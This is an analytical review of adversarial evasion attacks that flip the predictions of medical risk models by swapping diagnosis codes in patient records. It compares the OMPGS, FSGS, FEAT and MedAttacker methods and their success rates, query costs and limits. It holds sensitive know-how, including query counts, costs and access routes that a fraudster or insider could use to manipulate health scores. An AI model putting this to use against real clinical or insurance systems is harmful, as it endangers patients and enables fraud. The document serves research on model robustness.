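Wang and colleagues also used the model's gradients to avoid testing hundreds of thousands of changes. Their LSTM represents each code as a list of 70 numbers and multiplies that list by 1 if the code is present and by 0 if it is absent. An attacker with access to the model can therefore calculate how the score would change if the 0 or 1 moved slightly.

The method, OMPGS (orthogonal matching pursuit-based greedy search), calculates this gradient for every position in the record and keeps the few positions where it is largest (two to ten in the experiments). It then makes the full change at each of those positions, checks the actual score and keeps the best change. In the next round, it recalculates the gradients for every combination of the changes it has already selected, because the most promising positions may now be different.

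The gradient's error in predicting the effect of a full code change depends on how sharply the model's score curves. Wang and colleagues prove that a large gradient guarantees a minimum gain, but the guarantee weakens as the curvature increases.

OMPGS flipped the predictions for 98% of the patients in a minute or less per record. It needed an average of 2.06 changes when it tested two positions per round and 1.82 when it tested ten. FSGS needed only one, so the most damaging code was often not in the gradient's top ten. A model that appears to withstand one change in a test that uses gradients alone may have withstood only the changes that ranked highest by gradient.

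Checking the real scores still helped, since a variant that instead picked at random from the positions with the largest gradients needed between 2.4 and 2.9 changes. Dropping the gradient was much worse. A greedy search that tested two to ten randomly chosen positions per round flipped the prediction for only 10% to 25% of patients within the one-minute limit. Changing one code could flip the prediction for almost any patient, but a random search was unlikely to find that code.

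### Are smoother models easier to attack?

Wang and colleagues link γ to the shape of the model's score. The gradient at a record gives a straight-line prediction of the score at nearby records, and two numbers limit the error of that prediction. M limits how far the true score can fall below the line, and m limits how far it can rise above it. A smaller M means a smoother model. If m is positive, the score always curves downward, and γ is at least m/M. If m is zero or negative, the score may curve upward, so changes can reinforce one another, as B and C do in the example, and the theorem's guaranteed minimum for γ can be much lower.

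Wang and colleagues conclude from this that a smoother, more regular model is more "attackable". They tested this by training two other versions of the LSTM. In one, they forced all parameters to be positive, which makes the attack objective submodular. In the other, they replaced every parameter below −1 with a random positive number, which makes the model less smooth.

| Model | Accuracy | Average changes, OMPGS | Average changes, FSGS |
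|---|---|---|---|
| Positive parameters | 93.0% | 1.44–1.64 | 1.00 |
| Standard LSTM | 93.2% | 1.82–2.06 | 1.00 |
| Random replacements | 92.8% | 2.96–3.06 | 1.00 |

The OMPGS results fit the theory. The submodular model needed the fewest changes and the roughest model needed the most, although the models were almost equally accurate. But on the study's other dataset, which records network intrusions, the model with random replacements was slightly easier to attack than the standard one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the theory's bounds, which are looser for rough models, so their results depend more on the data.

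The FSGS column undermines the practical conclusion. All three models flipped after one change when the search was thorough enough, so the rough model was no more robust, only harder to attack with a shortcut that relies on gradients. "Attackable" here refers to how close an efficient search comes to the best attack, not how much damage that attack can do. A smooth model whose score barely responds to any five codes would be safe even with γ = 1, because the greedy search would achieve most of a very small gain.

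The theorem ensures that greedy search does well when γ is high, but it doesn't rule out good results when γ is low. A developer who made a model rougher to protect it would therefore remove the attacker's guarantee without ensuring that the attack does badly.

### A faster search

In *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) tried to make the search even more efficient. Their attack, FEAT, treats choosing which features of the record to change as a multi-armed bandit problem. It divides a limited number of trials between features that have given high rewards so far and features that might give higher ones. The reward is the wrong label's score minus the right label's score, plus 1 to keep it from being negative.

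FEAT first uses gradients to select the most promising features and tries each of them. For the next few rounds, it ranks them by

average payout + √(α · variance · log t / n) + log t / n,

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often the search has already picked that feature. The last two terms favour features with few trials, and a larger α strengthens this preference. FEAT changes the feature with the highest value each time. It then recalculates the gradients and starts again, until it reaches the budget or runs out of time. Unlike FSGS and OMPGS, it doesn't go back over every combination of earlier changes, so its cost grows in proportion to the number of rounds instead of doubling.

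Bao and colleagues tested FEAT on the same heart failure data, with a limit of six changes and 1,000 seconds per record. They also tested GradAttack, an older gradient method designed for text, and FEAT-B, a version of FEAT that picks its candidates at random and needs no gradients.

| Attack | Access | Queries per patient | Seconds per patient | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGS | Black-box | 58,000 | 482 | 0.84 |
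| FEAT-B | Black-box | 7,108 | 167 | 0.94 |
| GradAttack | White-box | 204 | 2.34 | 0.94 |
| OMPGS | White-box | 35 | 27.5 | 0.94 |
| FEAT | White-box | 20 | 0.35 | 0.94 |

FEAT's count of 20 queries leaves out its gradient calculations, which an outsider couldn't perform. FEAT-B's 7,108 queries are a fairer figure for an attacker who sees only scores. Using gradients cut the number of queries by a factor of about 350 but didn't raise the success rate. A limit on queries could stop an outsider from using FEAT-B, but it would do little against an insider with a copy of the model.

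The attacks could succeed with so few changes because the model relied heavily on a few codes. Bao and colleagues changed one feature at a time and measured the average effect on the score. The most influential feature moved it by 0.24, while most others moved it by less than 0.04. The seven features that the gradient step selected most often were all among the 20 most influential.

Wang and colleagues had found weaker signs of the same pattern when they looked for a single set of codes that would work against many patients. Five of the seven codes their attack chose were in the more sensitive half of the vocabulary, compared with the three or four expected by chance.

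### Why did the same search succeed less often?

FSGS flipped the prediction for essentially every patient in the 2020 study but only 84% in the later one. The shorter time limit is a better explanation than the limit of six code changes, which is more than enough if one change flips nearly every record. FSGS had 3,600 seconds per record in the first study and 1,000 in the second, and a search that runs out of time partway through its first round may never reach the code that would flip the prediction.

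The query counts support this. FSGS averaged 58,000 queries in 482 seconds, or about 120 per second. At that speed, however, a full first round of 826,000 queries would take almost two hours, longer than either study allowed. The 2020 version may have run faster by scoring many altered records at once. Alternatively, the searches may have stopped as soon as they found a flip, or covered only part of the grid. Trying all 4,130 codes in about 14 visits would take 58,000 queries.

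The two studies may also have calculated success differently. Bao and colleagues define the success rate over all test records, and their model labeled 93% of them correctly. If an attack can succeed only by changing a correct prediction, its success rate can't be much higher than 0.93. This would explain why four very different attacks all reached 0.94. In that case, FSGS flipped about 90% of the predictions it could have flipped, and the time limit has to account for a gap of 10 points instead of 16.

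The models may also have differed. Wang and colleagues describe an LSTM with tanh activation and no dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), while Bao and colleagues describe one with ReLU activation and dropout. But the two papers report nearly identical accuracy, so the models may have been more alike than described.

Small differences in these results deserve little weight. With α set to 0, FEAT flipped 89% of patients on a budget of four changes but only 84% on a budget of six. A larger budget only gives the attacker more options, so this drop must come from the search settings or random variation. With α set to 8, the success rate was about 93% on either budget. Four changes, one fewer than Ye and colleagues allow, were therefore enough for nearly all the patients FEAT could flip.

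### What the attacker was free to do

Almost all of the 826,000 possible changes are additions. The average record in the heart failure data of Ye and colleagues has 164 codes, so an attacker can choose among 164 deletions and more than 825,000 additions. The added code can come from any disease category and appear in any visit, no matter who recorded it or when.

Some of the visits open to the attacker may be empty padding. The LSTM takes 200 visits per patient, so both studies filled shorter records with empty visits. A patient with four real visits has 196 empty ones, or 98% of the total. Wang and colleagues define the possible changes as all pairs of a visit and a code, and they describe no rule that excludes the empty visits. Taken literally, this definition allows the attacker to invent a visit and add a diagnosis to it.

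If the empty visits follow the real ones, an appointment invented in one of them would also be the most recent in the record. The LSTM makes its prediction at the last step, so a code near the end has fewer later steps to dilute its effect. Sun and colleagues found a similar preference for recent entries in their hospital data. Repeating the FSGS test with the empty visits closed to the attacker would show how many patients' predictions still flip after one change. It would also test the model more fairly, because a clinic can't normally add a code without an encounter to attach it to.

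Wang and colleagues left the question of whether altered records still make sense to future work. When the attacker adds codes, the answer affects what counts as a successful attack. If the attacker adds a diagnosis of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle that often leads to heart failure, the risk score should rise. A doctor who trusted the altered record would make the same prediction, so a flip caused by this false diagnosis doesn't show that the model has a flaw.

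## How does an attack work with only the model's scores, 20 visits and five code changes?

When the attacker can reach 20 visits, Ye and colleagues allow about 850 possible code swaps. The attacker can try each swap individually, but there are trillions of ways to combine five of them.

MedAttacker searches these combinations using only the model's scores. It estimates which visits and codes matter most, then picks positions at random, favoring the important ones. At each position, it substitutes the most damaging code it can find. After each attempt, it adjusts the odds of picking each position based on how far the swaps moved the score.

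### Borrowing from attacks on text

Ye and colleagues adapted four existing black-box attacks on text as baselines, treating each visit as a sentence and each code as a word.

- DeepWordBug, from Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, ranks words by their effect on the score and misspells the top ones so that the model no longer recognises them.
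- TextBugger, from Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, ranks sentences, then the words within them, and gives each word the most damaging of five small edits.
- PWWS, from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, finds the most damaging synonym for each word and replaces words in an order that also reflects how much the original word matters.
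- RL-Attack, from Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, draws words and substitutes at random and raises the odds of choices that lower the correct label's score.

Misspelling doesn't work on medical codes, because a misspelled code is either invalid or stands for a different diagnosis. Ye and colleagues therefore had DeepWordBug and TextBugger choose substitutes by the same rule as PWWS. Their comparison tests only how well these methods pick positions, not the original attacks as a whole.

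DeepWordBug, TextBugger and PWWS rank positions and then change them in that order. Ye and colleagues argue that such a search can end with a mediocre combination, as in the earlier example, where greedy search took A and missed the stronger pair B and C. RL-Attack draws at random, so it can find such pairs, but it starts with equal odds for every word. MedAttacker also draws at random but uses scores to set the starting odds.

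### Scoring visits and codes

The visit contribution score measures how much visit t changes the model's output, given the visits before it:

ξ_t = F([v₁, …, v_t]) − F([v₁, …, v_{t−1}]).

To calculate this score for visit t, the attacker submits the record cut off after visit t and again cut off one visit earlier. DeepWordBug scores words in a similar way. Gao and colleagues point out that such a score is weak because it ignores everything that comes later, so they add a second score that starts from the other end of the text, which MedAttacker lacks.

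The omission could matter for chronic diseases, which recur throughout a record. If a patient has a hypertension code at ten visits, the first may raise the model's score a lot and the other nine may barely change it. The first visit then gets a high contribution score, even though changing the code there leaves the other nine in place.

The code saliency score uses the whole record, so it doesn't have this problem. It is the change in output when the attacker removes code c_i from visit t:

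ξ_t⁽ⁱ⁾ = F(V) − F(V − c_i).

The attacker removes the code only to measure its effect. The altered record still has a code in every position.

MedAttacker normalises the contribution scores to get p_v, the starting probability of choosing each visit. It normalises the saliency scores within each visit to get p_c, the starting probability of choosing each code once it has chosen that visit.

### Choosing a position and a substitute

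At each step, MedAttacker draws a visit from p_v and then a code in that visit from p_c. It tries every code in the substitute set S, which contains up to ten codes picked at random from the original code's category. For each substitute c, it calculates

Δμ = F((V − c_i) ∪ c) − F(V)

and keeps the one with the largest change. Chance therefore decides where to attack, while a direct comparison decides what to put there. Ye and colleagues didn't make the choice of substitute random as well, because they thought a single reward would struggle to train both choices at once.

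### Learning from each attempt

MedAttacker uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and reward. One attempt at building an altered record is an episode, with up to five steps when ε is 5. The reward r at each step is the score change from the best substitute. The return for step ℓ adds the rewards from that step onward, with less weight on later ones:

G_ℓ = r_ℓ + γ·r_{ℓ+1} + γ²·r_{ℓ+2} + … , with γ = 0.95.

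At this discount, a reward four steps later keeps 81% of its value, so an early swap gets credit for the later swaps it may have helped. RL-Attack uses a discount of 0.4, which cuts the same reward to under 3% of its value.

After the episode, the REINFORCE algorithm updates the probabilities, written together as Θ:

Θ ← Θ + α · Σ_ℓ G_ℓ · ∇ log π(a_ℓ).

Here π(a_ℓ) is the probability of the position drawn at step ℓ, and α is the learning rate, 0.001. The gradient ∇ log π(a_ℓ) points in the direction that makes this position more likely. Multiplying it by the return raises the probability most for positions that led to large score changes.

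The probabilities belong to one patient's visits and codes, so nothing MedAttacker learns about one patient carries over to the next.

### A worked example

A hypothetical patient has three visits and later develops heart failure. The model's decision threshold is 0.50, and the attacker can make up to two code swaps. To score the visits, the attacker submits four versions of the record, each a different length.

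| Record submitted | Score | Contribution of the last visit |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.20 | – |
| Visit 1 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Visits 1 and 2 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| Visits 1, 2 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

Visit 2, for a sore throat, lowers the risk slightly. A probability can't be negative, so this example sets the visit's contribution to zero. Dividing the other two contributions by their sum of 0.45 gives visit 1 a 40% chance and visit 3 a 60% chance.

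Next, the attacker removes each code in turn from the full record. The last column is the visit's chance multiplied by the code's chance within the visit.

| Visit | Code | Score without it | Saliency | Chance within visit | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401.9, hypertension, unspecified | 0.56 | 0.06 | 75% | 30% |
| 1 | 250.00, type II diabetes | 0.60 | 0.02 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 427.31, atrial fibrillation | 0.47 | 0.15 | 60% | 36% |
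| 3 | 786.05, shortness of breath | 0.52 | 0.10 | 40% | 24% |
| 3 | 729.5, pain in limb | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the draw lands on visit 3 and then on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The attacker tries three substitutes.

| Substitute | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 427.32, atrial flutter | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| 427.61, supraventricular premature beats | 0.55 | −0.07 |
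| 427.9, rhythm disorder, unspecified | 0.53 | −0.09 |

The attacker keeps 427.9 and earns a reward of 0.09, but the label is still 1. The second draw is hypertension in visit 1. Swapping 401.9 for 401.1 lowers the score to 0.51, for a reward of 0.02. The attacker has used both swaps, and the attempt has failed.

The return is 0.09 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.109 for the first step and 0.02 for the second. The gradient of log p is 1/p, so visit 3's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.001 × 0.109 / 0.60, or 0.60018. Visit 1's rises from 0.40 to 0.40005. After rescaling the two to add up to 1, visit 3's probability is 0.60004. Within visit 3, the probability of drawing atrial fibrillation rises from 0.60 to 0.60007.

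One update at this learning rate changes almost nothing, so the method needs a great many episodes to learn. RL-Attack uses a rate of 0.2 for choosing words. The same rate here would raise the chance of drawing atrial fibrillation to 61.4%.

The next episode starts from the original record. If the attack draws atrial fibrillation and then shortness of breath, swapping 786.05 for 786.07 (wheezing) might lower the score from 0.53 to 0.49, which would flip the label.

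### Details that a second team would have to guess

The example required several choices that Ye and colleagues don't spell out, the most basic being the sign of the score change. Under their printed rule, the attacker picks the substitute with the largest Δμ. Of −0.02, −0.07 and −0.09, the largest is −0.02, so the attacker would pick atrial flutter, the least useful of the three swaps. For a patient whom the model correctly predicts as positive, the attacker has to reverse the sign.

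For a patient correctly predicted as negative, the substitute rule is right, but the starting odds are doubtful because they favour codes that raise the risk score. An attacker who wants a higher score would usually rather replace codes that lower it. Three quarters of the patients in the heart failure data are negative cases, so the problem is not rare.

Ren et al. and Zang et al. avoid the problem by using the probability of the correct label, which the attacker always wants to lower. This would also fix all of MedAttacker's formulas. MedAttacker's actual program presumably does something similar, because the published example shows a positive patient's score falling.

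It is harder to tell how the attack handles negative scores, because Ye and colleagues say only that they normalise the scores. Two reasonable ways of normalising them give very different odds for the example's visits.

| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set negative scores to zero, divide by the sum | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the sum) | 34% | 28% | 38% |

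Setting visit 2's probability to zero excludes it permanently, because REINFORCE only raises the probability of positions that the attacker draws. Softmax, which PWWS applies to its saliency scores, gives every visit a nonzero probability. But the contributions differ by at most a few tenths, so softmax makes the probabilities almost equal, and the ranking that the attacker used queries to obtain has little effect.

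The reward is also ambiguous. If F(V) is the score of the current record, the reward for the second swap in the example is 0.02. If F(V) is the score of the original record, as in RL-Attack, the reward is 0.11, and the effect of the first swap counts twice.

Ye and colleagues also don't say that the record returns to its original form between episodes, but it must, because otherwise the changes would soon exceed the budget. They don't say whether one episode can draw the same position twice, which would waste a step. RL-Attack prevents such repeats.

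The largest gap is that the two versions of Ye and colleagues' paper leave it unclear whether the model uses any visits beyond the 20 the attacker can reach. If it does, the result depends on which 20 those are, since recent visits may give the attacker more influence. The other visits would also affect the contribution scores, because each score depends on all the earlier visits, including those the attacker can't reach.

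### Up to 25,000 queries for one patient

Ye and colleagues don't report how many queries MedAttacker uses, but we can estimate the number from its steps. Scoring 20 visits takes about 20 queries and scoring their roughly 85 codes takes about 85 more, so the attack uses about 105 queries before the first swap. Each step then tries up to ten substitutes, so a five-step episode takes up to 50 queries, and 500 episodes take up to 25,000.

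The figure of 500 comes from the setting "l = 500", which neither version of the paper defines. Elsewhere, Ye and colleagues use M for the number of episodes and ℓ for the steps within each episode. An episode can't have 500 steps on a budget of five changes, so 500 is most naturally read as the number of episodes. If it instead means 500 steps in total, there would be 100 episodes and 5,000 queries.

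Both totals are maximums, because some codes have fewer than ten substitutes and an attacker can stop as soon as the prediction flips. But most of the attacks fail, and a failed attack uses every episode. Storing the model's earlier answers would reduce the number of queries a little. Every episode starts from the same record, so the first steps can involve only about 850 different queries, while without stored answers they would use up to 5,000.

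A greedy search that kept the best remaining swap in each of five rounds would take about 4,150 queries, a sixth of MedAttacker's maximum. Like a full first round of FSGS, it would also find every swap that flips the label on its own, which random draws can miss.

Ye and colleagues didn't test this search. Their closest baseline is PWWS, but it ranks the positions only once, before making any swaps, and needs about 940 queries. MedAttacker's average success rate was 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points higher than PWWS's, depending on the dataset. In *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), a comparison of search methods for text attacks, greedy search outperformed PWWS by 2.5% on average, and PWWS used more queries in 8 of 15 experiments. Greedy search might therefore match MedAttacker on patient records with a fraction of the queries.

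### What if the service limits queries?

A limit on queries would make MedAttacker much less effective. Zang and colleagues capped their attacks on two commercial text services at 300 queries per sentence, because one service took about a second per query and charged about $0.20 per hundred. At those rates, 25,000 queries per patient would take about seven hours and cost $50. A fraudster who stood to gain thousands of dollars could afford that, but a service could easily notice thousands of nearly identical records from one customer.

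| Queries allowed | Left after the starting scores | Full episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 0 |
| 300 | 195 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 895 | 17 |
| 25,105 | 25,000 | 500 |

If the attacker has 300 queries, the starting scores alone would use a third of them. The attacker might do better to skip the learning and replace the most salient codes with their best substitutes.

A clinician who sees the score on a screen would need 69 hours to run 25,000 trials at ten seconds per edit. MedAttacker therefore suits someone with automated access, such as a customer of a cloud service or an insider who can run the model privately.

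Three of MedAttacker's researchers also worked on *TextHoaxer*, an attack on text that accounts for such limits and uses only the labels the model outputs. Ye, Miao and colleagues observe in that paper that real query budgets are usually tight, and they criticise earlier attacks for assuming unlimited queries.

### What if the service returns only labels?

MedAttacker depends on small differences between scores, most of which don't change the label. In the worked example, an attacker who saw only labels could still learn something about positions, because adding visit 3 changes the label from 0 to 1 and removing atrial fibrillation changes it back. But all three substitutes for atrial fibrillation leave the label at 1, so the attacker couldn't tell a fall of 0.09 in the score from a fall of 0.02. The reward would be zero, and the attacker would learn nothing from the update.

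For a patient with a score of 0.90, removing any one code would probably leave the label unchanged, so every saliency score would be zero. MedAttacker would then have to try combinations by guesswork until one changed the label.

Zang and colleagues adapted RL-Attack to this setting by giving each failed swap a reward of −1. That reward alone would work poorly, so they first trained the attack on a stand-in model whose scores they could see. Against three models they ran themselves, the adapted attack averaged between 28 and 70 queries per sentence. Someone attacking a health model would need a stand-in trained on similar patient records. An insurer's data vendor might have such records, but a patient wouldn't.

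*TextHacker* (2022) describes another label-only attack on text, which makes many random synonym substitutions and then reduces the changes. On a patient record, the attacker would begin by swapping dozens of codes and then restore as many as possible while keeping the wrong label. Swaps within the same disease category might not flip the label even if the attacker changed every code. If they did, the attacker might still be unable to get below eight or ten changes when the limit is five. The attack also requires a service that scores invented records, since a clinician could hardly make dozens of false entries in a real chart just to test them.

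Researchers who attack image classifiers now include both restrictions in the problem definition. In *GuidedRay* (2026), the attacker sees only the top label, can make at most Q queries, and must keep the change within a size limit.

### Which parts of MedAttacker do the work?

In the 2021 version of their paper, Ye and colleagues removed one part of MedAttacker at a time and attacked HiTANet on the heart failure data, which included 1,848 test patients. The patient counts below are calculated from their percentages.

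| Version | Success rate | Patients flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Full MedAttacker | 23.05% | 426 |
| Equal starting odds instead of scores | 22.19% | 410 |
| Codes drawn directly, without choosing a visit first | 20.83% | 385 |
| Substitutes drawn at random instead of by score | 18.02% | 333 |

Comparing substitutes by score matters most to MedAttacker's performance. Without this step, MedAttacker lost its advantage over RL-Attack in this test and flipped the predictions for fewer patients. RL-Attack flipped 347, even though it has neither the starting scores nor the choice of visit.

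That choice also uses the most queries. Trying ten substitutes takes ten queries per step, while drawing one at random takes one. If both versions ran for 500 episodes, the full method could use 25,000 queries and the random version only 2,500. Some of the 93-patient gap may come from those extra queries. Running the random version for ten times as many episodes would show how much.

Choosing the visit before the code accounts for 41 patients. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the fact that risk models also process records visit by visit. Choosing the visit first may also help the attacker learn faster, because 500 episodes of five steps give 2,500 draws, which is about 125 for each of 20 visits but only about 29 for each of 85 codes.

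The starting scores made a difference of only 16 patients. Ye and colleagues report one figure for each version, with no measure of variation between runs, so random draws could explain much of this gap. But the test may also understate the value of a good start, because 500 episodes give an attacker who begins with equal odds plenty of time to find the important positions. With only three episodes, the result would depend almost entirely on the starting odds.

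## How often does the limited attack succeed, and which limit matters more?

When MedAttacker could reach 20 visits and change five codes, it flipped the predictions for between 3% and 27% of test patients, depending on the disease and the victim model. Ye and colleagues then relaxed each limit in turn for one model. Letting the attack reach 40 visits helped about as much as letting it change 15 codes, but neither brought the success rate close to the 84% to 100% achieved when attackers could reach every visit.

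### The test

Ye and colleagues used three sets of insurance claims that a health information technology company collected. In each set, one patient in four goes on to develop the disease. The last three rows below follow from the averages above them.

| | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 12,320 | 11,240 | 9,540 |
| Patients in the test set | 1,848 | 1,686 | 1,431 |
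| Visits per patient | 38.74 | 39.09 | 41.05 |
| Codes per visit | 4.24 | 4.40 | 4.71 |
| Codes per record | 164 | 172 | 193 |
| Five changes as a share of the record | 3.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Five changes as a share of 20 visits | 5.9% | 5.7% | 5.3% |

Five changes are therefore about 3% of an average record and 6% of the part the attacker can reach. Both limits are looser for short records. The heart failure patient in Ye and colleagues' published example has only six visits and 23 codes, so a cap of 20 visits leaves the whole record within the attacker's reach, and five changes would be 22% of it. MedAttacker needed three changes, in two of the visits, to lower HiTANet's score from 0.70 to 0.33. The cap affects only patients with more than 20 visits, and Ye and colleagues don't say how many test patients have that many.

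### Success rates

The table gives the success rates for MedAttacker, for PWWS (its closest competitor) and for random substitutions.

| Dataset | Victim model | MedAttacker | PWWS | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | HiTANet | 23.05% | 19.97% | 1.62% |
| Heart failure | RETAIN | 8.98% | 8.77% | 0.97% |
| Heart failure | SAnD | 3.46% | 2.81% | 0.38% |
| Kidney disease | HiTANet | 21.89% | 19.69% | 1.25% |
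| Kidney disease | RETAIN | 8.84% | 9.13% | 0.59% |
| Kidney disease | SAnD | 12.93% | 14.18% | 1.90% |
| Dementia | HiTANet | 26.83% | 25.09% | 1.68% |
| Dementia | RETAIN | 14.68% | 14.26% | 1.26% |
| Dementia | SAnD | 4.40% | 5.38% | 0.70% |

MedAttacker has the highest success rate in six of the nine cases, and PWWS in the other three. Averaged over the three models, MedAttacker's rate is 11.83% for heart failure, 14.55% for kidney disease and 15.30% for dementia. For kidney disease, its lead over PWWS is fewer than four patients per model.

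Ye and colleagues suggest that MedAttacker does especially well on heart failure because that dataset is the largest and most varied. Results on the other two datasets don't support this explanation, since MedAttacker does best in two of three cases on dementia, the smallest dataset, but in only one of three on kidney disease.

The choice of victim model matters much more than the choice between MedAttacker and PWWS. On heart failure, MedAttacker flips nearly seven times as many of HiTANet's predictions as of SAnD's. Ye and colleagues credit MedAttacker's results against HiTANet to its picking a visit first, which may help it find the visits that matter most to a model that uses timing. That could explain why its lead over PWWS is widest on HiTANet. But PWWS doesn't pick visits first, and it also does best against HiTANet in all three datasets, so HiTANet is easier to fool with either attack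 in this test.

Ye and colleagues average their results across models to estimate how an attacker would do against an unknown model. The average depends on which models they chose. Leaving out SAnD would raise the heart failure figure from 11.8% to 16.0%.

### What happens when each limit is relaxed?

Ye and colleagues relaxed the limits only for HiTANet on heart failure. The patient counts are their percentages multiplied by the number of test patients, 1,848.

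| Visits within reach | Budget | Success rate | Patients flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 23.05% | 426 |
| 20 | 15 | 30.52% | 564 |
| 40 | 5 | 31.33% | 579 |

Tripling the number of changes allowed adds 7.5 percentage points to the success rate, and doubling the number of visits the attacker can reach adds 8.3. The two gains differ by 15 patients, which is too few to rank them from one run each, so it is safer to treat them as about equal.

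Which limit matters more also depends on the unit of comparison. One extra code change adds more than one extra visit, an average of 0.75 points against 0.41. But doubling the number of reachable visits adds 8.3 points, while doubling the code-change budget adds about 4.7. A defender who halves the reachable visits from 40 to 20 prevents only about a quarter of the successful attacks.

Reaching more visits can be so valuable because it gives the attacker new swaps to choose from, and some of them may be among the most damaging. A bigger budget only lets the attacker make more of the swaps already available. If the attacker makes the most damaging swaps first and their effects add up, each extra swap does no more damage than the ones before it.

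Two invented patients show when each limit matters. Both start with a score of 0.62, and the threshold is 0.50.

- Patient A's risk score depends on a few codes. In the open half of the record, the best five swaps lower the score by 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, and the next ten lower it by 0.002 each. The closed half contains one swap worth 0.06, one worth 0.02 and several worth 0.01 or less.
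- Patient B's risk score depends on many codes equally. Every swap in the record lowers it by 0.01.

| | Half open, 5 changes | Half open, 15 changes | All open, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.46 (flipped) |
| Patient B | 0.57 | 0.47 (flipped) | 0.57 |

Making ten more changes to patient A's record helps the attacker less than gaining access to one important code. Access to more visits doesn't help with patient B, because the new swaps are no better than the old ones. The results for HiTANet suggest that the test set contains both kinds of patient.

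Influential codes may well be rare, as they were in the heart failure model that Bao and colleagues attacked. If HiTANet is similar, when an attacker can't reach half of a record's visits, those visits will often contain an important code.

Which visits the attacker can change also matters. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues let their attack change any of a patient's five visits and found that it concentrated on the last one, especially when it changed drug codes. The models they attacked predicted when acute kidney injury would occur, so the pattern may not hold for heart failure. If it does, blocking changes to the latest visits protects the model far more than blocking changes to the oldest. Letting the attacker change the other half of the record could therefore have added much more or much less than eight points, depending on which 20 visits it could already change.

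### How far can these two comparisons be trusted?

Raising the budget from five to 15 steps per episode also gave the attacker more queries. If MedAttacker ran 500 episodes in each case, the maximum rose from 25,000 queries to 75,000. Opening more visits added only the queries needed to score them, so it worked as well as the larger budget with about a third of the queries.

However, both changes made the search harder. With 40 visits open, the same number of draws has to cover twice as many visits, and with 15 changes there are far more combinations to explore. MedAttacker may have missed successful attacks in both cases, so the true gains could be larger than the measured ones, possibly by different amounts.

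The average also includes patients whom the larger cap couldn't affect. If a third of the test patients had 20 visits or fewer, for example, the whole 8.3-point rise would come from the other two thirds, and the attack's success rate on them would have risen by more than 12 points. For patients with more than 40 visits, the attacker still couldn't reach some of the visits.

The conference paper by Ye and colleagues also leaves out both comparisons. A more serious problem is that its wording does not make clear what the figure of 20 visits means. If the researchers shortened the records to 20 visits, raising the figure to 40 gave the model more history as well as giving the attacker more visits to change. A longer history could make the model more accurate, leaving more correct predictions to flip, and could change how much weight the model puts on each visit. The rise to 31.33% would then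 not measure the effect of the attacker's reach alone.

Ye and colleagues never raised both limits together. If the two gains added up, an attacker with 40 visits and 15 changes would succeed for about 39% of patients. The rate could also be higher, because an attacker with more good swaps to choose from can make better use of extra changes.

### Does access to the model's gradients help?

Ye and colleagues also ran LAVA, the white-box attack, against RETAIN.

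| | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA (white-box) | 12.34% | 10.85% | 11.39% |
| MedAttacker (black-box) | 8.98% | 8.84% | 14.68% |

Without access to the model's internals, MedAttacker's success rate was 73% of LAVA's for heart failure and 81% of LAVA's for kidney disease. For dementia, MedAttacker flipped the predictions for about 47 more patients than LAVA did. An attacker who has only the model's scores is therefore not much worse off, at least if the service allows tens of thousands of queries.

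Ye and colleagues explain the dementia result by the small dataset, which they argue may prevent the model from learning its parameters well and so give LAVA inaccurate gradients. This explanation is weak as it stands, because LAVA takes its gradients from the trained model, and they are exact for that model however little data it learned from. Scarce data could still make the score change more abruptly from one record to the next, which would make the gradient a worse guide to the effect of a whole swap. But the dementia dataset is only 15% smaller than the kidney disease dataset, on which LAVA won.

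Against RETAIN, MedAttacker's success rate was 8.84% for kidney disease and 14.68% for dementia, while PWWS's was 9.13% and 14.26%. LAVA's was nearly the same for both diseases. RETAIN's dementia model seems to have been easier to fool with swaps whose effect the attacker measures directly, but LAVA didn't benefit. One possible reason is that LAVA's preference for few, inconspicuous changes restricted it more than the budget did. Ye and colleagues also don't say whether LAVA had to choose from the same substitute sets as the other attacks.

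Researchers could test the explanation by training RETAIN on smaller and smaller parts of the heart failure data and seeing whether LAVA loses its lead. In the conference version, Ye and colleagues leave out the argument about size and say only that black-box attacks can do better "in certain cases".

The dementia result can't mean that access to the model puts an attacker at a disadvantage. An attacker with a copy of the model could also run MedAttacker on it, privately and without a query limit, and keep whichever altered record works.

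### Why do attacks succeed so much more often without a cap?

The heart failure test on HiTANet is the closest match to the uncapped tests, which also involved predicting heart failure. The greedy search FSGS appears twice, once with the shorter time limit used by Bao and colleagues and once with the longer limit used in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*.

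| Attack | Victim model | Visits within reach | Code changes | Choice of codes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAttacker | HiTANet | 20 | Up to 5 | Same category | 23% |
| MedAttacker | HiTANet | 40 | Up to 5 | Same category | 31% |
| FSGS, 1,000 seconds | LSTM | All | Up to 6 | Any | 84% |
| FEAT | LSTM | All | Up to 6 | Any | 94% |
| FSGS, one hour | LSTM | All | 1 on average | Any | 100% |

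Limited access to visits probably explains only a small part of the gap between the first and last rows. Letting the attacker reach 40 visits, slightly more than the average record contains, closed only 8 of the 61 points between 23% and 84%. The visit cap's true share could be larger, because some patients have more than 40 visits and MedAttacker's search may have missed some successful attacks, but it would have to be several times larger to account for most of the gap.

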